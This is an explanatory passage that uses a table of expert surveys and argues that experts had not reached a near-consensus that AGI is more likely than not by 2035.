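The surveys don't show that a large majority of experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2035. Someone who followed only the AI companies and the most alarmed forecasters could easily conclude that experts had reached a near-consensus that it would arrive by then.

| Source | When people answered | Target | What the answers imply for 2035 |
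|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | machines do every task | less than a 50% chance |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation | far less than a 50% chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | less than about a 20% chance |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | AGI in a wide range of intellectual tasks | two-thirds of respondents say it arrives by 2031 |

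The institute's panel is the strongest evidence against a consensus, and this argument doesn't require multiplying medians. The experts each gave a year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI, assuming it arrives this century. If the median of those years is 2039, at least half of the panel gave AGI no more than a 25% chance by then. Their chances can only be lower without that assumption, and 2035 is four years earlier. At least half of the panel therefore thought AGI by 2035 was unlikely.

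The Cybernews result doesn't negate this, because it had only 103 respondents and they were judging an easier target. It does suggest that a near-consensus on 2035 might be possible if AGI is defined modestly enough, especially since more than a fifth of respondents thought the target had already been met.

Experts could also have shifted towards expecting AGI by 2035 since the spring. The institute's panel answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and all four sets of answers predate METR's report on Anthropic. But a near-consensus by December 2026 would require many people who thought AGI by 2035 unlikely in May to have changed their minds within seven months. When the institute compared the same people's answers nine months apart, about three-quarters had moved by no more than one level on its scale.
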